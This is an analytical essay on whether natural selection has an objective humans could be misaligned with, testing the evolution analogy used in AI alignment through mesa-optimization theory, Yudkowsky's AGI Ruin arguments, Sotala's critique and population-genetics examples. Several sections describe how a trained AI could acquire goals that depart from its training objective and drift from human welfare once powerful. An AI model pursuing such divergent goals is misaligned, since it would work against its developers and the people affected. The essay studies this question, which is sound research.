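# Does natural selection have an objective that humans could be misaligned with?

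## The argument from evolution and the terms it uses

The argument from evolution is an analogy that AI safety researchers use to explain how an AI system could end up with goals its developers never chose. It compares two processes that produce capable agents: natural selection, which produced humans, and training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an AI model so that it scores better on some measure. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps.

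1. Evolution optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at getting copies of one's genes into later generations.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They want food, sex, company and a good many other things, and plenty of them choose to have no children.
3. So a system trained for X need not pursue X.

The conclusion is only a "need not" claim, so it requires just one clear case in which a process selected for one thing and produced an agent that wanted another. Proponents offer humans as that case. The three steps don't give a probability that an AI system will turn out the same way. Even this weak conclusion depends on step 1. If evolution never optimised humans for anything, then human indifference to fitness is not an example of a missed target, and step 3 needs other support.

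### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides terms for stating the argument with some care. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function (a rule that gives each option a score) that is explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it and not by the cap.

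A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters for ones that perform well. It is called the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between models is the base objective. Sometimes the model it finds also runs a search, for instance by predicting the outcomes of several plans and picking the best. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for below, as "meta" is for above), and the criterion it uses to pick is its mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever goal training happened to find that led to good performance during training.

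Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, while outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers want. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things behave identically. They would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

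*Risks from Learned Optimization* also distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, the goal that an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioral objective. A brick's is to act like a brick, which is true but uninformative. The distinction matters for evolution because it is easy to see a process heading in some direction and credit it with a goal.

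### What the paper claims about evolution

The paper uses evolution as an illustration from another domain. Hubinger and colleagues write that, "to a first approximation", evolution selects organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment. Most organisms are not trying to achieve anything. A plant, for example, carries out heuristics that selection has already tuned. Humans do that too, but their brains also run goal-directed searches, which is how they can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. The objective in a human brain differs from evolution's, since people tend not to place explicit value on how common their alleles (their variants of genes) are in the population. When people pursue their own objectives in new ways, they can therefore do very badly by evolution's. The paper's possible example is the decision not to have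 children. In the paper's terms, evolution is a base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers.

In a footnote to the passage, the paper acknowledges that the situation with evolution is more complicated than the text presents and that its analogy is not expected "to live up to intense scrutiny." It offers the comparison as an evocative analogy and, "to some extent, an existence proof". A loose analogy can still help a reader grasp a concept, but an existence proof fails if the thing does not exist. The paper also sets out to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", partly because that term grew out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations.

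The paper goes back to evolution several times to explain why a base optimizer might produce mesa-optimizers at all, and why their objectives would differ from its own. Part of the explanation is a toy model. Suppose an environment has N different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and the base optimizer has a fixed amount P of optimization power to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on building a learned algorithm that does x units of optimising for itself in each situation, and spread the remainder over all N situations as ready-made heuristics. The total effort that reaches each situation is then

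(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and x dominates. In a varied enough world, it is better to build something that can work out an answer on the spot. Hubinger and colleagues place plants at one end of this trade-off, with simple policies that evolution tuned directly, and humans at the other. They call the model a toy with many questionable assumptions, and it does not cover which goals the resulting searcher will have.

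The paper's argument about goals rests on how much computation and built-in knowledge they require. Food, resources, community and mating correlated well with survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment, and a brain can pursue them directly without much computation. A brain that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that eating and avoiding pain serve that end. A small child would need to reason that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also couldn't infer from their senses that DNA existed, so selection would have had to build a model of it into them from birth, and everything selection builds in must pass through the narrow channel of the genome. The paper calls this channel an "information funnel" and itself notes that deep learning has no equivalent, since its algorithms set a network's weights directly.

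This argument assumes that evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, in a sense close enough to a training objective for the comparison to hold. The paper requires an optimizer to have an explicitly represented objective, but its passage on humans doesn't address whether evolution meets that requirement. Understanding the assumption about fitness requires looking at what selection does to a population.

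### What selection changes

A gene is an inherited stretch of DNA, and an allele is a variant form of a gene. An allele's frequency is its share of all copies of the gene in a population. People often use "gene" and "allele" interchangeably. *Mathematics, genetics and evolution* uses "gene" for the physical thing and "allele" for its type, but still calls allele frequency "gene frequency" because the phrase is so well established in the literature. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. An individual's genotype is the combination of alleles it carries, and its phenotype is the observable result, such as height or armour.

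An experiment on threespine sticklebacks shows how these terms fit together. Most of these small fish have armour plates when they live in the sea, but populations that move into fresh water repeatedly lose them because of selection on one gene. The fully plated allele is labelled C and the low-plated allele L. Researchers bred marine fish that carried both, released the offspring into four freshwater ponds and tracked the genotypes as the fish grew. According to figures reproduced in the LibreTexts textbook chapter *One-Locus Models of Selection*, 55% of the juveniles were CC, 23% LC and 22% LL, while 21% of the adults were CC, 53% LC and 26% LL. Counting two copies per fish, the frequency of L rose from 33.5% to 52.5% within the lifetime of one generation.

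The mixed genotype did best by far, but it cannot spread to the whole population, because when two LC fish mate, only half of their offspring, on average, are LC. Sexual reproduction breaks up genotypes but passes on alleles, so population genetics, the mathematical study of such changes, tracks alleles rather than genotypes.

Four processes alter allele frequencies. Natural selection does so when inherited differences lead some individuals to leave more offspring than others. Mutation changes DNA and is the ultimate source of new variants. Migration carries alleles into or out of a population. Genetic drift is change through chance. In a small population, for example, a landslide may happen to kill most carriers of an allele that had no effect on where they were. A biology textbook from Macmillan points out that only selection leads to adaptation. So "evolution" in step 1 of the argument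 can only mean selection, though other processes always act on the population too.

Fitness is the quantity in which biologists describe selection, and it comes in several kinds that are easy to run together. Absolute fitness is the expected number of offspring of an individual of a given type. Mean fitness is the average of absolute fitness over the whole population. Relative fitness is a type's absolute fitness divided by that mean, and it decides whether the type becomes more common. For survival alone, the LC sticklebacks had a relative fitness of about 2.3 and the CC fish about 0.4. (Geneticists often divide by the fitness of the best type instead. It makes no difference to the predictions, because any common divisor cancels.)

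Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton defined in 1964, is an individual's effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by how closely related the relative is.

### Three offspring against four

The difference between absolute and relative fitness is easiest to see in a simple example. A population starts with 1,000 each of two types, A and B, that reproduce asexually. Each A leaves 3 offspring and each B leaves 4, and then the parents die.

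| Generation | Number of A | Number of B | Share of B | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 3.50 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 57.1% | 3.57 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 16,000 | 64.0% | 3.64 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 64,000 | 70.3% | 3.70 |
| 4 | 81,000 | 256,000 | 76.0% | 3.76 |
| 5 | 243,000 | 1,024,000 | 80.8% | 3.81 |
| 6 | 729,000 | 4,096,000 | 84.9% | 3.85 |
| 7 | 2,187,000 | 16,384,000 | 88.2% | 3.88 |

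After seven generations B makes up almost 90% of the population. There are more than two thousand times as many As as at the start, and they are still tripling every generation. Their share is shrinking only because B is growing faster.

The general rule is short. If p and q are the shares of B and A, and W<sub>B</sub> and W<sub>A</sub> their absolute fitnesses, then after t generations

p<sub>t</sub> / q<sub>t</sub> = (p<sub>0</sub> / q<sub>0</sub>) × (W<sub>B</sub> / W<sub>A</sub>)<sup>t</sup>.

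(4/3)<sup>7</sup> is about 7.49, so there are 7.49 Bs for every A. Only the ratio of the absolute fitnesses affects this result. If A and B instead have fitnesses of 0.6 and 0.8, the ratio is still 4 to 3. After seven generations the population falls from 2,000 to about 238, but B's share is still 88.2%. The shares alone therefore do not show whether the population is growing or shrinking. *Seeing the forest for the trees*, a simulation study of a method for predicting how well populations will fit new environments, warns conservationists that a genotype can spread within a shrinking population, because every genotype in it has low absolute fitness.

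Something similar happened in a macaque that researchers had infected with a strain of simian immunodeficiency virus carrying a piece of HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, they gave it an antiretroviral drug, and the amount of virus in its blood fell, which means that the original strain now had an absolute fitness below 1. According to LibreTexts, a resistant mutant then went from undetectable in week 13 to the entire viral population in week 20, while the total amount of virus climbed back. The mutant gained in numbers as well as in share, though selection guarantees only the gain in share.

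### Three places to press on step 1

The table above looks like optimisation because B's share and mean fitness both rise every generation, with mean fitness approaching a ceiling of 4. But the model assumes that each type's fitness stays the same whatever the mix of types, and it leaves out sex, mutation and drift. Real populations have most or all of these complications. Does selection still maximise anything when they are included, or does the steady rise occur only in very simple cases?

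If natural selection does maximise something, it could be an allele's share, an organism's inclusive fitness or a species' numbers, and these can move in different directions. In the version of the example where the population shrinks, B's share grows while the species heads for extinction, and LibreTexts notes that genetic conflicts can lower the fitness of the individuals who carry the genes. Within a few sentences, Hubinger and colleagues name the inclusive genetic fitness of organisms as evolution's objective and then measure human indifference to it by how little people care about the frequency of their alleles. Switching between the two hardly matters for an illustration but matters more for an existence proof, since a person with a large family in a fast-growing population can have many offspring while their alleles lose share.

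The remaining doubt is about the word "misaligned". The paper defines inner alignment as a relation between two objectives, so if selection has no objective, there would seem to be nothing for humans to be misaligned with. But while the paper requires an optimizer to explicitly represent its objective, it defines a base objective as just "whatever criterion the base optimizer was using" to choose between systems. A criterion in that loose sense is whatever in fact decides which variants persist, and nobody needs to hold it as a goal. One could then speak of selection-misalignment when a process selects for X and produces an agent that pursues something else. Whether this weaker notion is enough for the argument, or loses what made the word "misaligned" useful, depends partly on what fitness is.

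## The case that selection optimises for fitness and humans miss the target

Most versions of the argument from evolution descend from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He states it most bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Point 16 is about the loss function, the score that a training program reduces, which corresponds to the base objective. Yudkowsky claims that training a system hard on a loss function, even an exact and simple one, doesn't give it an internal copy of that function to pursue in new conditions. His evidence is evolution, "the only case we know about", which produced humans who don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness.

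In point 15, Yudkowsky argues that humans diverged from fitness long after they became intelligent. By his rough dating, farming arrived about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year run of fast human development. The divergence came later still, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection could respond. People also began to reflect more on themselves, and culture shaped them more. Many of the conditions that had kept human wants close to fitness failed at about the same time. He thinks an AI whose abilities grew quickly could go through something similar.

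Point 21 is an attempt to explain why abilities would carry over to new situations when goals would not. Someone with a false belief about where the water is goes thirsty, so training or selection can correct such errors. But a goal that agrees with the loss function in every situation so far, and departs from it elsewhere, causes no such failure until the new situations arrive. On this account, human abilities carried over from the ancestral environment to the Moon landings, while human goals became less closely tied to fitness. Yudkowsky says that selection had optimised our ancestors "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else".

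He also expects readers to object that training has less of an information bottleneck than the genome. He replies that evolution, unlike their other data points, is a case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. That is a fair reason to take the human case seriously, but it is still one case, so the argument depends heavily on whether "this one thing" describes it correctly.

### A maker with no mind

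The language of these texts can make evolution sound like a person whose wishes humans have failed to meet. In the older essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky calls inclusive genetic fitness the "sole and absolute obsession of the blind idiot god". An obvious objection is that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* opens its case against the analogy with that point. It adds that the problem is easy to fix by referring to something like a loss function instead of a goal.

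Long before this, Yudkowsky had denied that evolution has a mind. *An Alien God* describes the mistake of imagining an "Evolution Fairy" who looks over nature and promotes the genes she thinks helpful. Genes for better rattles became more common among rattlesnakes because the rattles caused more copies of those genes to reach the next generation. Yudkowsky guesses that snakes with better rattles survived more often. The rattle may also help animals that would otherwise step on the snake, but that isn't why snakes have rattles.

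Yudkowsky uses the same idea to explain why nature looks so badly designed. Foxes seem built to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape foxes, which would be an odd plan for a single designer. He argues that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations, each a separate change in the genes of foxes or of rabbits. Old elephants starve when their last teeth fall out. A painless death wouldn't make their genes spread any less, but it wouldn't make them spread any more either, so selection doesn't favour it. The human retina has its light-sensitive cells behind the nerves that serve them, which leaves a blind spot. Turning it around would take several simultaneous changes. A mutation that made only one of them would blind its carrier, so selection would remove it even if it were a step towards a better eye.

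Selection is still not random. Mutations arise by chance, but carrying certain genes correlates with leaving more offspring, and over millions of years this correlation produces eyes and legs. This is why Yudkowsky places evolution closer to a god than to television static. The objection about goals therefore doesn't refute his position as he states it, but he needs another meaning for "objective", one that doesn't require anyone to hold the objective.

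### What the word "objective" has to do

His essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* supplies most of that meaning. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who proposed that individual organisms carry out adaptations (traits that selection has shaped) rather than calculate how to maximise their fitness. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to the food they most needed fifty thousand years ago, when both were scarce. The same taste now leads people to ice cream. A person who deliberately set out to maximise inclusive fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

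The essay then uses a screwdriver to separate four things that the word "purpose" blurs together. The screwdriver's cause is the mind of a designer who imagined turning a screw. Its shape is metal and a handle. Its consequences may include a cut hand. Its meaning depends on the user, so a murderer may see it as a weapon and a child may see it as a chisel. Only the shape is in the screwdriver itself. A taste bud also has a cause, a shape and consequences, but its cause is of a different kind. Over thousands of generations, ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and had children, until the allele for liking sugar had spread through the population. "Evolution did it" is shorthand for that history. The glossary entry *Adaptation Executors* on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, describes evolution as "just a historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact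 reproduce".

On this reading, calling fitness the objective means that it was the selection criterion (whatever in fact decided which variants stayed) and that it explains why organisms have the design they have. A good reason to give fitness this role, instead of something humans like, is that when pleasure and reproduction conflict, the variant that leaves more copies persists. A mutation that made its carriers enjoy sex far more but also left them sterile would disappear at once, however much sex they had. Likewise, the desires for food, status and friendship spread only in forms that led on average to more descendants.

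The sources are less consistent about which quantity selection acted on. Yudkowsky writes "inclusive reproductive fitness" in one place in *AGI Ruin* and "relative inclusive reproductive fitness" in another. In *An Alien God* he speaks of genes becoming more frequent. *Evolution*, another LessWrong glossary entry, names relative reproductive fitness as the single criterion. These measures can give different results, as they did for type A in the earlier table, which grew in number while its share shrank.

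That looseness does little harm to the claim that humans aren't trying to maximise fitness, because hardly anyone is trying to maximise any of these quantities. It matters more for point 16, which depends on the target being very exact and very simple. If even such a target fails to get into the product, a vague one such as "human values" looks hopeless. But the essays themselves describe many separate populations, with no foresight and no common scorekeeper, and whether they amount to one exact criterion is a question for population genetics. If they don't, humans are an example of a messy criterion producing messy wants, and we can conclude less from them about what an exact criterion would produce.

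### Is selection an optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues set the strictest test for an optimiser, requiring both an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Selection has something like a search, since mutation and sex produce new variants and some of them persist, but it has no represented objective. When a programmer trains a network, code computes the loss and stores it in memory, whereas nothing in a pond of sticklebacks holds a fitness value. The fitness figures for the plated and unplated fish exist only in the researchers' records, and the fish would have lived and died in the same proportions if nobody had counted them.

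Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, and they state that a system doesn't qualify just because its behaviour maximises something. Evolution therefore isn't an optimizer by their strict definition, even if selection always increases some quantity, although the same paper calls it a base optimizer. But the paper's definition of a base objective requires only a criterion of selection, which evolution has. In a footnote, they also leave open whether a system needs internal search to have coherent objectives.

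Yudkowsky defines optimization more broadly, as a process that brings part of the world into a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would be very unlikely to arise by itself. Eyes and wings easily meet the second condition. The first is harder to meet because it requires an agent with preferences, and Yudkowsky denies that evolution is one. If an observer supplies a ranking, such as by number of surviving gene copies, selection meets the definition. But so would a great many other processes if the observer were free to choose any ranking.

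In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system by what it does over time, without requiring an agent. The system moves from any of a broad set of starting states (the basin of attraction) towards a much smaller set of target states, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley. Billiard balls aren't, because a small nudge to one of them changes where they all end up.

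Selection in a simple model meets this definition, as the earlier example of types A and B shows. With four offspring per B and three per A, there were about 7.5 Bs for every A after seven generations. If a disease that affects only B then kills nine Bs in ten, there are 0.75 Bs per A, and B's share drops to 43%. But (4/3)<sup>8</sup> is almost exactly 10, so eight more generations bring the ratio back to about 7.5. The basin is every mixture that contains some Bs, and the target is a population made up entirely of Bs.

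The basin of attraction has limits. If the disease kills every B, nothing in the model brings them back. If the climate changes so that A leaves five offspring, the population moves towards all A instead. Real populations also face rivals and parasites that are themselves changing, so the target may keep moving, and the definition then fits much less well.

Even where Flint's account of optimizing systems fits natural selection, it doesn't supply the target that the argument from evolution needs. In the example, the target is a population in which everyone is B. Other genes would have other targets, and none of them would be high inclusive fitness. Fitness differences determine which way the population moves, like the slope in Flint's valley. An individual B that wants sugar instead of descendants doesn't miss the target, because its wants matter to the target only through their effect on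 how many offspring it leaves. Flint also treats all life on Earth as an optimizing system, but the target there would presumably be something like life continuing, which is very different from any individual's fitness.

Flint also asks how separate the part of a system that optimises is from the part being optimised. The two are clearly separate when a robot moves a vase, but they can't be separated in a tree. Selection looks more like the tree, since, according to *An Alien God*, whatever happens to the genes happens because of the genes. AI training looks more like the robot, since one piece of software computes the loss and adjusts a distinct network, and developers can rewrite the loss function without changing the network. This is a real difference between selection and AI training, but it bears more on how well people can steer training than on whether an optimised system can fail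 to adopt the criterion used to optimise it.

So selection counts as an optimizer under Flint's definition in stable conditions, and under the loose definition, which requires only a criterion. It doesn't meet the strict definition. The argument can use the loose definition as long as none of its conclusions depend on the strict one.

### Fitness, or mating and hunting?

More than one description may fit a criterion in the loose sense. Zack Davis works through this problem in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between Doomimir, who expects disaster from AI, and Simplicia, who doesn't. Doomimir puts the case in machine-learning terms. The optimizer was a greedy local search through mutations and recombinations, so it could keep only changes that helped immediately. The training task was inclusive fitness in the ancestral environment, and the test was the modern world. The first solution the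 search found did not carry over. Parental love, for instance, once tracked the spread of a parent's genes quite well, but people now have many ways of caring for those they love that have nothing to do with allele frequencies.

Simplicia replies that one can define fitness as "that which got selected for". By that standard, a farmer who breeds cows for milk is really breeding them for fitness, because the cows that give more milk leave more calves, but nobody talks about farmers this way. If people described nature as they describe the farmer, they would say that selection optimised humans to mate, hunt, gather, find allies and avoid disease. Humans do want most of those things, so it starts to look as though selection produced what it selected for.

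Doomimir never really answers this. He points to breeding experiments that went wrong, such as one that selected insects for small groups and produced insects that ate larvae, and Simplicia grants that the results of selection can surprise a careless breeder. The earlier example of the sterile mutation gives a better reply. Selection favoured mating only so far as it led to offspring, so "mating" describes the criterion correctly only while mating produces offspring. The farmer's case differs because he checks the milk. He would stop breeding from a cow that had many calves but gave no milk, whereas nothing in nature checked for mating as such.

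I don't think this completely answers Simplicia's point, because she can say that people were shaped by the pressures they actually faced, not by an abstract summary of them. She also blames the mismatch on how little guidance selection gave. The only feedback was the number of copies, with nothing more specific about which drives to instil, while AI developers can give detailed feedback on billions of examples. Her hypothetical aliens, looking at early humans, could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun and not about allele frequencies. That would make the human outcome predictable even though it didn't match the selection criterion.

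Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares address a simpler objection, that plenty of people want children, in *A lot of people want kids*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a treatment for children that parents would welcome even though it does nothing to spread their DNA. It has no harmful side effects and leaves the child's personality intact. They expect it would eventually become ubiquitous, and conclude that people like having children and families but don't care about propagating DNA. Most humans, they write, care about "proxies, like friendship and love and family and children".

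*The Evolution Argument Sucks* answers that DNA molecules were never the point. An organism could carry extra copies of its genome in every cell at very little cost, and organisms generally don't, because extra copies of the molecule aren't extra descendants. What counts is the inherited trait, whatever material carries it. That seems right, and it weakens the thought experiment: a child who passed on the same traits by some other chemistry would be no loss to fitness in the sense that matters. It leaves contraception and chosen childlessness where they were, since those pass on nothing by any chemistry. The critic accepts that the human case shows a process can select by one criterion and produce an agent with other goals, and objects only to stronger conclusions. (Other critics dispute the failure itself, on the ground that there are eight billion humans.)

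### Which claims depend on an objective

People who defend the argument often have to defend several claims at once, and these claims don't all stand on the same support.

The claim that humans do not optimise for fitness is about psychology. Someone who wouldn't give up music for one more great-grandchild is trading fitness against something else, whether or not selection has an objective, as long as fitness can be defined. But we can conclude very little about AI from this claim alone. Humans don't optimise for their number of freckles either, and nobody calls that a missed target. Indifference to fitness counts as a miss only if a process selected humans using fitness as its criterion.

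A much stronger claim is that an AI that valued goodness only as humans value fitness would bring about a poor future. Humans value something close to fitness, namely their children. Loving one's children and leaving descendants went together when people had few options, but the two separate as options multiply. For example, a parent would still love a child whose genome someone had replaced. An AI that cared about something close to human welfare might likewise drift far from it once it could remake the world. One objection is that even a modest regard for people might lead a very powerful AI to treat them decently. This dispute is about AI systems and extreme options, and it does not depend on whether evolution has an objective.

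Yudkowsky uses evolution as evidence for the claim that training will produce an AI with values like that. Evolution can show that this is possible if fitness was a real selection criterion and not just a name for whatever survived. His expectation that it will happen again requires much more, because selection would have to resemble training in whatever respects caused the mismatch. In point 16, he suggests that the mismatch arises because the first solutions a limited optimization process finds do well on the loss function without having it as their own goal.

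A proponent may also grant that evolution is too incoherent to have a goal, but reply that human wishes conflict too. A future AI might therefore find no clear goal to respect in humanity, just as people find none in natural selection. That is a reason to worry about how an AI would regard people, but it doesn't restore the evidence from human evolution, because if selection had no target, humans can't be an observed case of missing one.

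## The case that fitness measures selection and is not its target

Simplicia's farmer breeds cows for milk, and the high fitness of good milkers is only a by-product of his choices. Kaj Sotala's LessWrong post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* develops the same idea into a full objection to step 1. He argues that selection favours particular traits, that the environment determines which ones, and that biologists use fitness to measure how strongly selection favours them. On this account, fitness is a measure of selection, not its objective.

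Sotala's main example is the peppered moth. Most peppered moths in England used to be light, because birds had trouble seeing light moths on pale surfaces. When factories blackened some cities, dark moths became harder to spot and grew common there. Pollution later fell and light moths took over again. Sotala gives made-up numbers for the sooty period. If a moth has 300 offspring and 1% survive to breed, its fitness is 3. A dark allele that raises survival to 1.33% raises fitness to 4. Types A and B in the earlier table have these same fitnesses, so the dark allele's share would grow as B's does. In clean air the light allele has the advantage, so for Sotala "selection increased fitness" describes both the spread of dark moths and the return of light ones.

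Sotala contrasts this with training a network to classify pictures, where the developers reward the same thing from start to finish. He thinks evolution is more like a process whose selection criteria keep changing, in an important sense at random. Sometimes the spread of a trait itself alters what selection favours, as with trees that shade one another or bacteria that make toxins. He also did what he admits was a light skim of two evolution textbooks, and found neither describing evolution as a process that optimises for genetic fitness.

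### A breeder who wants light moths

In Sotala's worked example, a moth breeder takes the place of the birds. He prefers light moths and owns 100 moths of various shades. For simplicity, one gene with a light allele and a dark allele affects their colour, and the light allele has a frequency of 0.60. He breeds from every moth with two light alleles, 75% of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark alleles. (Other genes or the environment may also affect colour, so some moths with two dark alleles look light enough to him.) Each chosen moth contributes 100 sex cells, each carrying one of the moth's two alleles.

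| Genotype | Moths | Share that breeds | Breeders | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-light | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Mixed | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark-dark | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80% | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele makes up 5,400 of the 8,000 copies, so its frequency rises from 0.60 to 0.675. The original moths carried 120 light copies and 80 dark ones, so each light copy left 45 copies on average and each dark copy left 32.5. These are the alleles' absolute fitnesses. Dividing them by 40, the average over all 200 copies, gives relative fitnesses of 1.125 for light and 0.8125 for dark. Multiplying the light allele's original frequency of 0.60 by its relative fitness of 1.125 gives 0.675 again.

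Sotala finds it odd to describe this as optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder chooses moths by their wing colour, and fitness measures how much his preference helped the light allele. If he began to prefer dark moths, the dark allele would have the higher fitness. Whatever a breeder favours has the highest fitness by definition.

The oddness is clearer if we continue the example. Suppose the moths mate at random and the breeder keeps the same standard. In the next round the light allele rises from 0.675 to about 0.74, but its relative fitness is only about 1.10, because the average moth is now lighter. When every moth is light-light, the breeder has everything he wanted, but the allele's relative fitness, which supposedly stood for his objective, has fallen to exactly 1, its neutral value. Mean fitness looks more like a goal, since the share of moths he accepts rises from 80% towards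 100%. Whether mean fitness also rises in nature is a separate question.

A measure can also be an objective, as the loss in AI training is. But the breeding, like selection in the stickleback ponds, would turn out the same if nobody calculated fitness.

### Why the moths turned light again

Sotala next replaces the breeder with birds and points out that every equation stays the same. A commenter on the post, leogao, accepts the equations but denies that the two cases are alike. The breeder could draw "light" or "dark" from a hat and then arrange the moths' lives so that the chosen colour left more offspring. In nature, the environment determines which colour is favoured. Dark moths spread because they survived and reproduced better, and light moths later spread for the same reason.

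The two descriptions lead to different predictions. Someone who thought selection was optimising moths for darkness would have had no reason to expect light moths to return, but someone who thought selection favours whatever survives and reproduces could have predicted their return from knowing how birds hunt and that the air was getting cleaner. Another reply to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* makes a similar point: fitness together with knowledge of the environment lets one predict new cases, while a list of traits selected for in the past does not.

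Sotala has a partial answer, because he also describes the moths as optimised for a colour that fits their environment. Camouflage predicts the reversal as well as fitness does. But camouflage would matter little in a wood without birds, and avoiding predators matters little for an animal that never reproduces. One can keep widening the description until it becomes "leaves more copies". That covers every case, but nobody could use it to work out a moth's colour without also knowing about birds and soot.

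The widest description of what selection favours can account for trade-offs between traits, which the narrower ones cannot. Suppose an allele improves a moth's camouflage and raises its survival by 10%, but also cuts the number of its eggs by 15%. Since 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935, the allele declines, although selection favours both camouflage and eggs. A list of favoured traits cannot predict this unless each trait is weighted by its effect on fitness. Fitness therefore provides a common scale for weighing traits against each other, as well as a measure of the result, which is a fairly good reason to call it the selection criterion in the loose sense.

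### One rule for every environment

Another commenter tries to recover a single target by including the environment in it. Animals in a cold place do better with long fur, and if they move somewhere warm, short fur does better. But selection favoured the rule "long fur if cold, else short" throughout, and some animals do follow rules like this. Extending the rule to every situation an animal could meet would give an enormous conditional strategy that spells out inclusive fitness in full.

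This is hard to accept as a claim about which alleles spread. As long as the cold lasts, an animal that always grows long fur and an animal that follows the conditional rule have the same coat, so selection cannot favour the rule. Sensing the temperature may also reduce the number of offspring. If carriers have 1% fewer offspring, the ratio of rule-followers to the rest falls to about 37% of its starting value after 100 generations, and to below 1% after 500. The commenter expects species that stay in the cold to lose their adaptations to heat, because unused complexity reduces fitness. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent inclusive fitness. The commenter thinks that even humans who deliberately maximised it would probably have done worse for most of our evolution, because they would have made too many mistakes.

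No peppered moth followed the rule "dark if sooty, else light". Soot changed which moths were common, so the rule describes the population over many generations.

The commenter's stronger point is that selection always favours everything that agrees with its criterion in the conditions it actually meets. Evolution could not have selected for inclusive fitness without also selecting for traits such as fur, nests and parental care. If that is right, Sotala can't show that fitness isn't the criterion just by listing the traits that selection favoured, since selection could favour those traits and still have fitness as its criterion.

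### Selection of and selection for

The trait view also has a problem, which a puzzled reader of Sotala's post raised with an example. If someone claims that evolution selected humans to have two eyeballs, and humans do have two eyeballs, what would it take for the claim to be false? Inferring the targets of selection from the traits that exist today makes the view true automatically.

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a property, which occurs when the surviving individuals have it, from selection *for* a property, which occurs when having it helps them survive. Suppose dark wings helped moths escape birds, and the allele for dark wings also lengthened the antennae, but longer antennae didn't affect survival. There would then be selection for dark wings but only selection of long antennae. An experimenter could test whether there is selection for dark wings by painting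 light moths dark. If the painted moths escaped birds no better than before, the claim would be false, however common dark moths had become.

There is probably no selection for fitness in this sense, or at least none in addition to selection for traits. Nobody can raise a moth's fitness without changing its colour, its eggs, its other traits or its surroundings, because fitness sums up what all of those do for reproduction. This is the best support for Sotala's claim, since the causes of a moth's success are things like wing colour, and fitness isn't one more cause alongside them. It doesn't refute leogao, who can agree about the causes and still hold that wing colour counted only through its effect on survival and reproduction.

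### Whether "the fittest survive" is an empty claim

If fitness only measures who left more offspring, then "the fittest survive" seems to mean that the survivors survive. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on fitness quotes the biologist C. H. Waddington, who described the fittest individuals as those most effective at leaving sex cells to the next generation. The entry concludes that evolutionary theory seems to need either a definition that protects it from the charge of tautology (being true by definition) or a different account of its content. The same charge threatens step 1, because "Evolution optimised humans for fitness" would be uninformative about human history if it meant only that the traits that persisted did so.

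Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, answers the charge by separating the theory into its parts. One part is true by definition: if different genes reproduce at different rates for non-random reasons, and nothing counterbalances this, gene frequencies will change. The other parts, that such selection has often happened and that it produced a great deal of evolution, are empirical claims that biologists have to test by observation. Kimbrough states all this without the word "fitness", which he introduces afterwards as a measure of the intensity of selection. His view is close to the thesis Sotala put forward more than forty years later.

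The definition of fitness still needs care. Kimbrough imagines identical twins, one of whom dies in an accident before reproducing while the other has many offspring. If fitness were the number of offspring actually left, genetically identical individuals in the same environment would have very different fitnesses, which most biologists find anomalous. Counting expected offspring, as the usual definition does, avoids this. For a species with two parents, fitness is

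W = ½ × Σ i p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of having i offspring, and the half is there because two parents share each one. An animal with an even chance of 0 or 12 offspring has a fitness of 3, whichever of the two happens.

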